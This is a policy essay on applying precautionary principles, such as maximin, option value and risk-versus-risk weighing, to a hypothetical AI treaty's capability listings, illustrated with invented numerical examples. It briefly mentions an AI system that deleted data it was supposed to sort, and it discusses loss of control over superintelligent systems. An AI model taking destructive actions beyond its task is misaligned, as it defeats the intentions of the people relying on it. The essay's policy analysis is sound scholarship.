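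Ruin differs from a very large loss because no later win can make up for it. A bet might double a gambler's money 99 times in 100 and take all of it the other time. The expected result of each round is almost twice the stake, but a gambler who keeps betting everything will almost certainly end with nothing. If the rounds are independent and each has a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 37 per cent for a hundred rounds when *p* is 1 per cent. Stefánsson's hundred unlisted capabilities, each with a negligible chance of catastrophe, raise a similar problem.

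On this argument, a government should judge the total chance of disaster across generations of AI, because small chances accumulate. How fast they accumulate depends on whether *p*, the chance of ruin in each generation, stays the same. If developers learned enough from each generation to halve the chance of ruin in the next, starting from 1 per cent, the total would stay below 2 per cent however long they continued. If more capable systems were also harder to control, *p* would rise and the total would grow faster than in the gambler's case. The argument from ruin therefore still depends on evidence about how *p* changes as the technology develops.

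This reply also fits some AI dangers better than others. A hospital can usually recover from a cyberattack, and a country can usually recover from a year of many such attacks. Hacking tools would threaten ruin only if an attack could spread through shared systems faster than their operators could repair them. Losing control of a system much more intelligent than humans is closer to the kind of harm Taleb and his co-authors have in mind.

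Their answer to the paralysis charge works as long as restrictions themselves pose no risk of ruin. But their rule covers any "action or policy" with a suspected risk of severe, widespread harm, and a worldwide ban is a policy. If critics identified a suspected risk of ruin from the ban itself, its supporters would have to show with near-certainty that it was safe.

### A duty in international law

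The reply so far concerns what governments would be wise to do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges them to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that the level of worry among many leading AI experts is enough for AI to meet the Rio Declaration's test of serious or irreversible damage, and that disagreement among scientists does not excuse delay. They compare the position of small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the science was less settled. Vanuatu's ambassador said then that "the proof, we fear, will kill us," so his group could not wait for conclusive proof.

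The Rio text could be read as merely permitting governments to act, so Druzin and colleagues draw a duty from a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal linked precaution to the general duty of due diligence, and held that the duty applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues also cite the right to life, which human rights treaties protect and several international courts can enforce. They conclude that states must regulate AI and cooperate in doing so.

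The legal basis is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite much of the authority against it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Some lawyers think the principle applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also want AI developers to bear the burden of proving safety, but they concede that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

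They also answer critics who say that regulation would sacrifice AI's certain benefits to a speculative danger. These critics often cite Sunstein, but he supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In those cases he asks only that governments choose cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal they have already set. The goal itself does not have to pass a full cost-benefit analysis.

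That is a fair answer to people who complain about lost benefits, but it does not help with a restriction that might itself cause a catastrophe. The least burdensome way of stopping AI development in one country could still hand the work to a more reckless one. A duty to prevent extinction would also leave most of the conference's work undone, because it would oblige governments to act but would not settle which capabilities they should list. Due diligence presumably also applies to the plausible dangers of listing a capability.

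### Maximin as a case for regulating AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on international law. He responds to the argument in *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough to base policy on it. He points out that governments have long acted against dangers they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. When a new technology poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he argues, officials should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and for AI that means regulating now. One of his examples is California's bill SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models. The governor later vetoed the bill.

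Tokson also defends the experts' estimates, arguing that a forecaster can divide the path to extinction into stages and look for precedents for each. AI already beats people at chess and Go, which is some evidence about whether it will surpass them generally. One AI system was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted the data instead, which is some evidence about whether machines will do what their makers intend. And humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Multiplying the estimates for the stages gives a rough probability of extinction.

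This defence is hard to reconcile with maximin, which Gardiner reserves for cases where probabilities are unknown. If the estimates are good enough to use, officials do not need maximin. An ordinary calculation of expected value would justify very expensive precautions against a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure that Tokson attributes to a majority of experts in one survey. If the estimates are worthless, they cannot show that the threat is substantial. Tokson probably needs to argue that the estimates are good enough to show that the danger is credible but too rough for exact calculations.

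He allows that officials might reject a rule because they expect AI's uncertain benefits to outweigh its uncertain harms, but he does not consider that regulation could lead to a catastrophe. This omission matters little for basic safety requirements like those in SB 1047, but much more for a ban on tools that also defend power grids.

### Sunstein's later doubts

Sunstein has since returned to maximin, with AI among his examples. He focuses on Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In ignorance, they cannot even list the outcomes. Knightian uncertainty comes in degrees. For example, an official may know only that the chance of a catastrophe lies between 1 and 5 per cent. Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, but that new technologies can produce it. He asks on what basis anyone could decide whether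 the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

Sunstein defends maximin against two objections from economists. The first is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it, giving up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a terrible outcome. He replies that under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows that the chance is slight. The second, from Milton Friedman, is that uncertainty does not exist because people's choices show which probabilities they are acting on. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that this would not prove the dogs know the odds.

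His own doubts about maximin concern the benefits it gives up. Suppose one option has a best result of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first. That may be right if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but if hardly anyone would notice the difference, following the rule means giving up the chance of a much better result for almost no benefit. A society could also ruin itself by following maximin against every danger whose probability it did not know. It might spend so much on removing one possible catastrophe that it had nothing left to address a very bad but not catastrophic outcome with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He adds that removing the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

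Officials should therefore consider how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. They can often estimate both roughly even when they have no probabilities. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he counts AI among such cases. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result. But he notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which earlier writers offered as good cases for maximin, now look badly out of date as examples.

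### When the precaution may be the catastrophe

All these versions assume that taking the precaution is the safer choice. The philosopher Neil Manson challenges that assumption in what he calls the catastrophe principle, which holds that the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is reason enough to take precautions against it. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain his objection using Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The standard reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of self-interest and rewards those who follow the evidence. Manson similarly argues that any precaution might lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle would forbid the precaution too.

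Such a story is easy to invent about the software listing. A ban might leave in place a flaw that later lets an attacker bring down several countries' power grids. It might also push the work into a secret military project that loses control of its system.

Some real choices have the same structure. Phillips-Robins points out that research on new pathogens might help to stop the next pandemic or might start it, that missile defence might reduce the deaths in a nuclear war or set off the escalation that leads to one, and that AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. He also notes that no policy on pandemics removes the worst case entirely, so a rule requiring officials to remove it cannot help them choose between policies. The treaty conference would be in the same position if a catastrophic attack remained possible whether or not it listed the capability.

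Even in the case of climate change, Gardiner's own example, there may be catastrophic risks on both sides. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) say that philosophers who apply a catastrophe principle to climate change assume the world can avoid disaster at fairly low cost. They reply that nobody knows in enough detail what a working global carbon-free energy system would look like, or how to build it in time, and that the measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own. One country's strict policy might also send polluting industries abroad, or provoke voters into electing a government that does nothing. A treaty on AI could fail in both ways.

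### Which threats count

Most defenders answer Manson by refusing to count far-fetched catastrophes. Hopster argues that officials may let a threat's severity lower the standard of evidence for acting only after they have found good grounds for taking the threat seriously. Some people fear that 5G telephone networks will cause enormous harm to health, but the fear has no credible scientific basis, so the size of the imagined harm does not lower the standard. The same test rules out a supposed catastrophe from an AI ban if its only support is that it could happen "for all anyone knows".

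The test is harder to apply when the evidence is doubtful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simulation gives a 10 per cent chance that AI attacks will cut off power to several countries for months, and experts think there is a 50 per cent chance that the simulation is right. Multiplying the two figures gives 5 per cent. The more the experts doubt the simulation, the smaller the product becomes and the less likely the threat is to meet the test. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson think doubt about an estimate should instead make people more careful.

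Hopster answers that it depends on whether the outcome stays fixed. If the committee is asking about that particular power cut, weaker evidence does make it less credible. The doubt may also mean that a longer power cut than any in the simulation is possible, but that is a different outcome, which the committee should assess separately. This seems broadly right, although the product is strictly a minimum, because the power cut might also happen even if the simulation is wrong.

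Setting the threshold is also a problem. Turner and Hartzell warn that a high threshold would require the evidence whose absence was the reason for precaution. Phillips-Robins argues that officials cannot set a sensible threshold without using probabilities, and that once they have these, they might as well compare costs and benefits. Hopster reasonably replies that evidence can be good enough to show that a threat is real but too poor for a calculation, where a best guess would give false precision.

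A plausibility test answers Manson's objection in its original form, which required only that a catastrophe be possible. It does not help when the conference faces credible catastrophes on both sides, the case Steel raised against any minimum standard of evidence.

Hartzell-Nichols, who wrote the 2004 paper with Turner under her earlier name, deals with this case by arguing that a measure against one catastrophe is not an appropriate precaution if it creates a new threat of catastrophe. This rules out, for instance, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet if doing so could itself cause a catastrophe. The principle therefore never requires a measure that threatens catastrophe, so it does not contradict itself.

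The word "new" would matter to the conference because a full listing that merely failed to stop attackers would create no new threat, while one that drove developers into secret projects might. If it did, the conference would have to look for another measure, such as licences. Hartzell-Nichols's principle avoids the contradiction, but it would recommend nothing in the hardest cases, where every available measure created a new threat of catastrophe. The capability would then stay unlisted by default, even though leaving it unlisted was also dangerous.

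### Whether the reply covers only easy cases

Steel objects to Gardiner's conditions on different grounds. He thinks they avoid incoherence by making the decision too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe that every alternative might bring, many rules of choice recommend it, including rules that often disagree with maximin. Maximin's success in such a case is therefore no evidence that people should follow it when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or is only partly effective. Critics of precaution would accept the easy cases and point out that real disputes involve hard tradeoffs. Gardiner's principle escapes the charge that strong precaution is incoherent, but is arguably trivial as a result. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that the principle captures people's intuitions even about the central cases.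 It argues that a handful of separate precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better.

Steel is right that the easy case cannot settle the hard ones. A rule for easy cases would still have some use in a treaty. Governments often neglect precautions that have few drawbacks, for the reasons Sunstein gives, and a rule that all parties had accepted in advance would make it harder for one of them to delay an obvious listing. Leaving the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system may be such a case, since most countries would lose little by giving up that option. But a state that feared a surprise attack might argue that automatic retaliation prevents nuclear war, and the other parties would have to examine that claim before they could call the case easy.

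### What would show that catastrophe lies on one side

The catastrophe threshold ends the paralysis only when one option has a credible route to catastrophe and another does not. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) formalizes a closely related condition for choosing between an option whose consequences people understand well and one that is open to surprises. Officials give some weight to circumstances they have not foreseen and multiply it by the smallest advantage the well-understood option would have in those circumstances. They should choose the well-understood option if the result is larger than the other option's weighted advantage in the circumstances they have foreseen.

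Suppose, using invented figures, that the weight is 0.1 and the safer option would be better by at least 500 if a surprise came. The product is 50, so the safer option wins unless the other is ahead by 50 or more in foreseen circumstances. If surprises could also go against the supposedly safer option, its smallest advantage would be negative, and the case for precaution would fail unless that option was already ahead in foreseen circumstances. AI presents this difficulty because nobody has lived with unrestricted systems of the most advanced kind or under a worldwide ban on them.

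Both sides may also exaggerate. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the term "red line event" for an event whose expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and raises the question of what happens if the regulator greatly overestimates its probability or severity. A company that wanted to avoid a listing would have an equal motive to exaggerate the disasters the listing might cause. The expert committee should therefore ask for the same quality of evidence for each side's claims.

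The case for one-sidedness looks strongest for superintelligence, because extinction is so much worse than losing even very large benefits. But Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, and Phillips-Robins lists authoritarian rule sustained by technology among possible future catastrophes. A secret project might also lead to the extinction that the treaty was meant to prevent. Supporters of a halt would need to show that inspectors could find such projects in time, and that the inspectors' powers could not help entrench a dictatorship.

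For software flaws, the committee would need evidence about both attack and defence. It could test whether unlisted systems, working without direction, can disable realistic copies of power and water networks faster than operators can restore them. It could also compare networks whose defenders have the tools with networks whose defenders do not. If defenders without the tools suffered more ordinary break-ins but no lasting collapse, the risk of catastrophe would come from leaving the capability unlisted. But if attackers outside the treaty could build the same systems within months, a full listing might expose the networks to the same catastrophe, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between the options. Licences might restore the difference, provided they reached the organisations whose failure would be catastrophic and did not supply attackers with the tools.

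## The reply that limits precaution to irreversible harm

Other defenders of precaution care more about whether a harm can be undone than about its size. A country can rebuild after a disastrous flood, but a small forest may never grow back once loggers clear it. Governments that took this view would tolerate mistakes they could correct later and reserve special caution for the rest.

Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is hard to undo because anyone with a copy can run or alter the model, and no treaty can recall the copies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that users can readily remove a model's safeguards after release, and that later improvements can make it much more capable than its safety tests suggested. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model only as an online service can still withdraw it. A conference that postpones publication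 therefore keeps the option of deciding later, which it would lose by allowing publication.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Two papers brought the idea into environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied development that permanently destroys a natural area. Their example, as Sunstein (2008) describes it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, was a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to loggers. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain figure with its average choose irreversible projects too often, even if they have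 no particular dislike of risk.

The planners' mistake is to decide as if they would never learn anything more. If they leave the forest alone this year, they can still build the road next year, when they know more about traffic and how much people value the trees. If they build it now, the new information is useless to them.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set this out in a model with two periods. Development in the first period cannot be undone in the second, and the uncertainty about future benefits disappears between the two. Option value is then the difference between two averages:

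*average of the best choice in each case − best choice on average*

The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. It is zero if waiting reveals nothing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model's weights now would bring benefits of 12. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication also causes a loss of 100. The expected value of publishing is 12 − 10 = 2. Never publishing is worth 0, so a conference that compared only these two options would allow publication.

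Suppose the conference can wait for one period. The delay cuts the benefits from 12 to 9, but tests reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer then publishes the weights only if the model is safe.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 12 − (0.1 × 100) | 2 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, publish only if it is safe | 0.9 × 9 | 8.1 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 9 − (0.1 × 100) | −1 |
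| Wait, learn nothing, keep the weights closed | no benefit and no loss | 0 |

Waiting is by far the better choice if the conference learns what it needs to know in the meantime. If it learns nothing, its best option afterwards is to keep the weights closed, and it should have allowed publication at the start.

By Fisher's formula, option value in this example is 8.1, which is how much learning is worth to a conference that waits. But the conference gains only 6.1 from being able to wait, because publishing immediately would have been worth 2. Writers on business investment, following Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, use "option value" for this smaller figure. The two measures are equal only when waiting would be the best choice even without any prospect of learning, though Fisher treats them as equivalent. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) discusses them as separate concepts. The 6.1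 is more useful for a treaty, because publishing immediately becomes the better choice once delay would do more than that much additional damage.

### Sunstein's principle and two meanings of irreversible

Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this idea. When regulators face an irreversible loss and do not know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to give up something, not necessarily money, to keep the ability to prevent it. In the example, the conference gives up 3 of the 12 in benefits. Sunstein cites Judge Richard Posner, who argued that uncertainty about the climate is a reason to act early, because modest cuts in greenhouse gases now would create the option of stopping global warming later at lower cost.

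This principle avoids paralysis because it adds a penalty, an "irreversibility premium", to whichever option closes off choices, rather than forbidding any option. The conference can then compare the options as before. The principle is much closer to cost-benefit analysis than to strong precaution, and the conference cannot use it to decide until somebody estimates the premium.

The word "irreversible" also needs a careful definition. Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible in one sense, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it does not call for a special principle. He thinks environmentalists have in mind two meanings that are more useful.

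One sense of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. A company that spends money on advertising cannot recover it if the product fails, and it has also lost the chance to wait for better information. The other sense comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique. If tigers die out, neither money nor another species can replace them. Sunstein thinks it is a mistake to treat such things as equivalent to a sum of money, though he accepts that their value is finite, since people will pay only so much to protect them. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) later extended the distinction to public health, with the overuse of antibiotics among the examples.

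Irreversibility in the economic sense, the loss of flexibility, justifies extra precaution only if useful information may arrive later. Irreversibility in the ethical sense, the loss of something unique, matters even when the outcome is certain, but uniqueness alone doesn't determine how much extra precaution to take. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the economic sense, but the permanence of the copies does no harm if the model turns out to be safe. The deaths of patients in an attack on a hospital would be irreversible in the ethical sense as well.

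For the proposal on software flaws, the economic meaning favours a fairly narrow listing. Parties could prohibit anyone from publishing the weights of models that find and exploit flaws without direction, but let companies offer such models as online services that they can shut down. Attackers might still misuse a service before its operator noticed, and a thief who copied the weights would end the parties' flexibility just as publication would. But the conference could later reverse a decision to allow the service, which it could not do once the weights were published.

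### Whether waiting teaches anything

Economists who have modelled the spread of AI disagree about how societies learn of its dangers, and so give different advice about delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

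In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt the technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance that the disaster arrives at that moment, multiplied by the chance that the sector is stuck with the technology, multiplied by the lost output and lasting damage that would follow. As time passes without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls and more sectors should switch. Gradual adoption is best even for a planner who is not averse to risk. Faster growth can also be a reason to adopt more slowly, because they assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the benefits still to come when growth is fast.

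In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead considers harms that people discover only by using the technology. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI system brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods and has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 30 in each. On average, using it loses 2 per period. But if one period of use shows whether the system is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it, the government should allow it. The expected loss in the first period is 2, while the second offers a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10, which is worth 6. If the government delayed instead, it would not learn whether the system is harmful.

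The argument depends on the government being able to withdraw the system. If it could not, it would expect to lose 2 in both periods. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, it may be best to adopt partly at first, which limits the damage and still gives some chance of discovering it.

Developers can't publish weights to only some people, because anyone can copy them once they are public. The nearest substitute for a partial release is access through an online service. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about when companies should adopt AI, makes a similar case for pilots. A pilot lets a company learn, at limited cost, how the technology works in its own organisation while keeping the option of full deployment. A treaty could let developers offer a listed capability to a limited group of users and require the developers to report what happens. The reports would still leave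 out what people might do with the model after removing its safeguards, so testers would have to try that themselves.

Tests do not have to be perfect to justify a delay. Suppose the tests in the publication example never flag a safe model as dangerous but miss some dangerous ones. Each miss leads to publication, with benefits of 9 and a loss of 100, so missing every dangerous model would reduce the value of waiting by 0.1 × 91 = 9.1. Waiting is still better than publishing now if the tests detect more than about a third of dangerous models. The threshold depends on these figures, but the example weakens the complaint that a delay is pointless unless testing can show conclusively whether a model is dangerous.

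### Irreversible losses on both sides

A delay can also do permanent harm. Someone may die of a disease that a listed capability would have helped to cure, though estimating how often that would happen requires evidence on the benefits of AI. A listing may break up a research team whose members take their knowledge into other work. Companies also can't recover the money they spend on compliance. Under a strict rule against irreversible harm, these losses would count against listing just as an attack would count against publication, so the rule would paralyse the conference again.

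Sunstein accepts this objection. He writes that environmental regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and his example is again the switch from coal to nuclear power. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, a policy's costs may be irreversible as well as its benefits. Some economists have concluded that governments should wait before they spend heavily on cutting emissions, the opposite of Posner's view. Sunstein sides with Posner because, after comparing the size and likelihood of the permanent losses on each side, he thinks those from warming are larger.

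American courts have had the same difficulty. For many years, some federal appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and readily halted projects that might cause it. They made an exception where halting the project would itself do irreparable damage. Stopping work on a logging road, for example, might prevent foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms in each case, although it expected that likely environmental damage would usually justify a halt.

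The objection defeats a strict rule but not the case for option value. In the publication example, the calculation already includes the harm of a one-period delay, as the fall in benefits from 12 to 9. Supporters of waiting should also include deaths during the delay, as far as anyone can estimate them. If the total harm from the delay were large enough, publishing now would be the better choice under the same calculation.

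Analysts can easily count the permanent losses from releasing a model and overlook those from withholding it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares several ways of releasing a powerful model, from access through the developer's own service to unrestricted publication. It includes a one-time loss from the permanence of published weights, separate from the harm of ordinary misuse. Keeping a model closed can also cause one-time losses, for instance if someone breaks into the company that holds it, a government captures that company for political ends, or a failure cuts off all its users at once. Commey sets these losses at zero in the baseline but varies them in other runs. A treaty's experts should do the same, and should also ask whom a restriction actually delays, since it does not delay anyone who can get a similar model elsewhere.

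*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning justifies caution in more situations than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to accept less now for more later. A dying patient is an extreme case, because a safer medicine in five years does not make up for having none today. The harm from waiting may also fall on the poor, as Sunstein warned about precaution in general.

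### How often parties remove a listing

Waiting was worth 8.1 because the developer published the model once tests had shown it to be safe. Under a treaty, the developer could do that only if the parties lifted the listing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that a decision taken in stages is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later. If the parties lift a needless listing with probability *d*, waiting is worth 8.1*d*. That beats publishing now, which is worth 2, only if *d* is above about 25 per cent.

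The best evidence on removals from lists comes from wildlife trade. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bans most commercial trade in species listed in Appendix I and allows trade under permit in those listed in Appendix II. *Fifty years of CITES listings* covers every proposal to add a species to either list since 1975. By 2025 the two lists contained about 41,400 species, and the parties had removed fewer than 2 per cent of all the species they had ever listed. Of the species added in roughly the past thirty years, they had not removed any or moved any from Appendix I to Appendix II. About 85 per cent of the listings dated from before the convention had formal biological and trade criteria.

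Species are sometimes removed from the CITES lists. According to IISD's *CITES marks 50th anniversary, grants protection to 77 new species*, governments at a recent meeting took the bontebok, a South African antelope, off Appendix II after successful conservation. They also moved the Guadalupe fur seal and a conifer called Parlatore's podocarp from Appendix I to Appendix II because their condition had improved. But the same meeting gave new protection to 77 species, so the lists are still growing.

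Estimating *d* from the 2 per cent removal rate requires knowing what share of listings are needless, because the parties are right to keep many species listed. If the parties removed only needless listings, a 2 per cent removal rate would mean *d* was above 25 per cent only if fewer than 8 per cent of listings were needless. In the publication example, 90 per cent of the models held back would turn out to be safe. If the same share of listings were needless, *d* would be about 2 per cent, and waiting would be worth less than 0.2.

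That comparison is probably too pessimistic about an AI treaty. An endangered species may need decades to recover, whereas a few months of testing might show that a model is harmless. Companies that wanted to sell the model would also press for its release. But the CITES record suggests that drafters should not assume parties will remove unneeded entries from a list unless they are required to.

The drug treaties offer only limited evidence on whether listed substances are later removed. UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, explains that a commission of governments controls a substance by adding it to the schedules of the 1961 or 1971 convention. Experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) review the science. WHO officials reporting on a revision of the guidance for these reviews expected it to make assessments more precise, but did not expect it to take any drug off the schedules.

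There may be good reasons to make it difficult to remove a capability from the list. Sunstein notes that people sometimes want less flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens. Governments that expect heavy lobbying from AI companies may want a list that a later, weaker conference cannot easily undo. Making removal difficult gives up option value, so it makes more sense for a capability that governments are confident is dangerous than for one they have listed to learn more.

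### Provisional listings, expiry dates and required testing

A conference that wanted to keep both options open could list a capability provisionally while experts studied it. The drug treaties allow provisional controls, which governments first used when new synthetic drugs began to spread rapidly. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group, urged caution because these controls bypass scientific review. The criticism is fair if a provisional listing replaces the review, but less so if the listing lasts only until the review is finished.

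A provisional listing may also become permanent out of habit. Sunstein discusses a ruling in which Judge Stephen Breyer argued that a court should stop a project whose effects the government has not yet studied, because officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one they have just begun. The same reasoning supports listing a capability before thousands of companies depend on it, but it also suggests that officials who have enforced a provisional listing for years will be slow to give it up.

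An expiry date deals with that problem by changing what happens when the parties fail to agree. An ordinary listing stays in force until enough governments vote to remove it, whereas a listing with an expiry date ends unless enough of them vote to renew it. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues works this way. The Stockholm Convention's time limits on many exemptions have the opposite effect, since restrictions tighten as the exemptions run out.

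An expiry date is not enough by itself. If the listing in the publication example lapsed after one period and nobody had tested the model, the developer would publish it with the same 10 per cent chance of danger and smaller benefits. That option is worth −1, which is less than publishing at the start.

Even with perfect tests, a listing on a dangerous model might lapse because governments could not agree to renew it. How much this matters depends on the size of the possible loss. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, publishing now would have an expected value of −88, so the best alternative to a temporary listing would be a permanent one, worth 0. The temporary listing would be worse than the permanent one if the parties let more than about 8 per cent of listings on dangerous models lapse. Automatic expiry therefore suits capabilities that might do moderate harm. For a possible catastrophe,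 it would be safer to keep the listing in force and require the parties to vote on it again by a fixed date.

Gans argues that governments that choose delay also need policies to ensure that the learning takes place. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before anyone releases the weights of a model that might help people build weapons of mass destruction. A treaty could attach a testing programme to each provisional listing, with named laboratories, a budget and a deadline for results. Developers would have to give the testers access to their models, including versions without safeguards. Developers that wanted to publish would have a reason to cooperate, and governments that preferred a permanent ban could not get one by not doing the tests.

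## The view that each listing should be decided by weighing risk against risk

Limiting precaution to catastrophes or permanent harm gives the treaty conference no way to decide when a listing might cause the same sort of harm as the capability. Some writers conclude that precaution needs no special trigger. They would have the conference estimate the effects of each option, including side effects, and choose the one that leaves the least total harm.

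### Optimal precaution

Jonathan Wiener, who wrote *Risk versus Risk* with John Graham, calls his version of this view optimal precaution. He accepts that governments must often act before they have proof. But he thinks they should add precautions only as long as each one removes more risk than it creates, which they have to judge case by case. Sunstein (2003) cited Wiener's chapter *Precaution in a Multirisk World* among earlier criticisms of the precautionary principle that stress the range of risks at stake. Sunstein used that range to show that the strong principle gives no advice, whereas Wiener is more interested in how officials should choose once they recognize those risks.

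Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, says officials should look for the side effects of every option, weigh them against the target risk, and then search for a "risk-superior move", an option that reduces several risks together. For example, car airbags in the United States were saving adults but killing children. Having children ride in the back and designing airbags that adjusted to the occupant protected both groups, whereas just having more or fewer airbags could not.

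Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a review for the European Environment Agency, describes a similar way to avoid trading one risk for another. Nitrites in bacon can turn into chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a closely related compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals. Licences for defenders are also an attempt to reduce one risk without increasing the other, though the danger from a stolen hacking tool is harder to neutralise than the danger from nitrites.

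Side effects have side effects of their own, and an official who tried to trace them all would never decide anything. Wiener would have officials study a further effect only when the likely improvement in the decision justifies the expense and delay. He also wants regulators to plan for revision through continuous monitoring and scheduled reviews, although he admits that companies find it hard to invest when the rules keep changing. He makes an exception for risks that might end civilisation, because nobody could learn from the first mistake. He thinks those risks give the strongest case for acting in advance, but that officials must still ask whether the precaution could also cause a catastrophe.

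### The software listing in numbers

Suppose the conference puts figures on its proposal about software flaws. The figures here are invented, and the unit could be billions of dollars. If the capability is dangerous, leaving it unlisted leads to a loss of 100. A full listing averts 50 of that, since attackers outside the treaty keep their tools, but causes a loss of 10 through weaker defence and other side effects. Licences for defenders avert 40 and cause a loss of 3. If the capability is benign, there are no attacks to avert, but the parties still lose the 10 or the 3.

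With *p* as the probability that the capability is dangerous, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Loss if dangerous | Loss if benign | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listing | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Full listing | 100 − 50 + 10 = 60 | 10 | 10 + 50*p* |
| Licences for defenders | 100 − 40 + 3 = 63 | 3 | 3 + 60*p* |

The break-even probability is the probability of harm above which a restriction is expected to do more good than damage. In this example it is the cost of the restriction divided by the loss it would avert:

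- Full listing beats no listing when *p* is above 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent.
- Licences beat no listing when *p* is above 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 per cent.
- Full listing beats licences when *p* is above 70 per cent, because it averts 10 more and costs 7 more.

The conference should therefore leave the capability alone if *p* is below 7.5 per cent, grant licences if it is between 7.5 and 70 per cent, and adopt a full listing if it is higher. The 20 per cent figure matters only if the conference does not consider licences. In that case, at a probability of 30 per cent, it would choose a full listing, with an expected loss of 25, although licences would reduce it to 21.

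Other rules of choice do not use *p*. Maximin compares options only by their worst results. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest. If the capability is dangerous, the best available result is the loss of 60 under a full listing, and listing nothing falls short of that by 40. If the capability is benign, the best result is no loss, and a full listing falls short by 10. Licences fall short by 3 in both cases.

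| Rule | No listing | Full listing | Licences | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Best below 7.5% | Best above 70% | Best in between | Depends on *p* |
| Maximin (worst loss) | 100 | 60 | 63 | Full listing |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall) | 40 | 10 | 3 | Licences |
| Strong principle | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | None |

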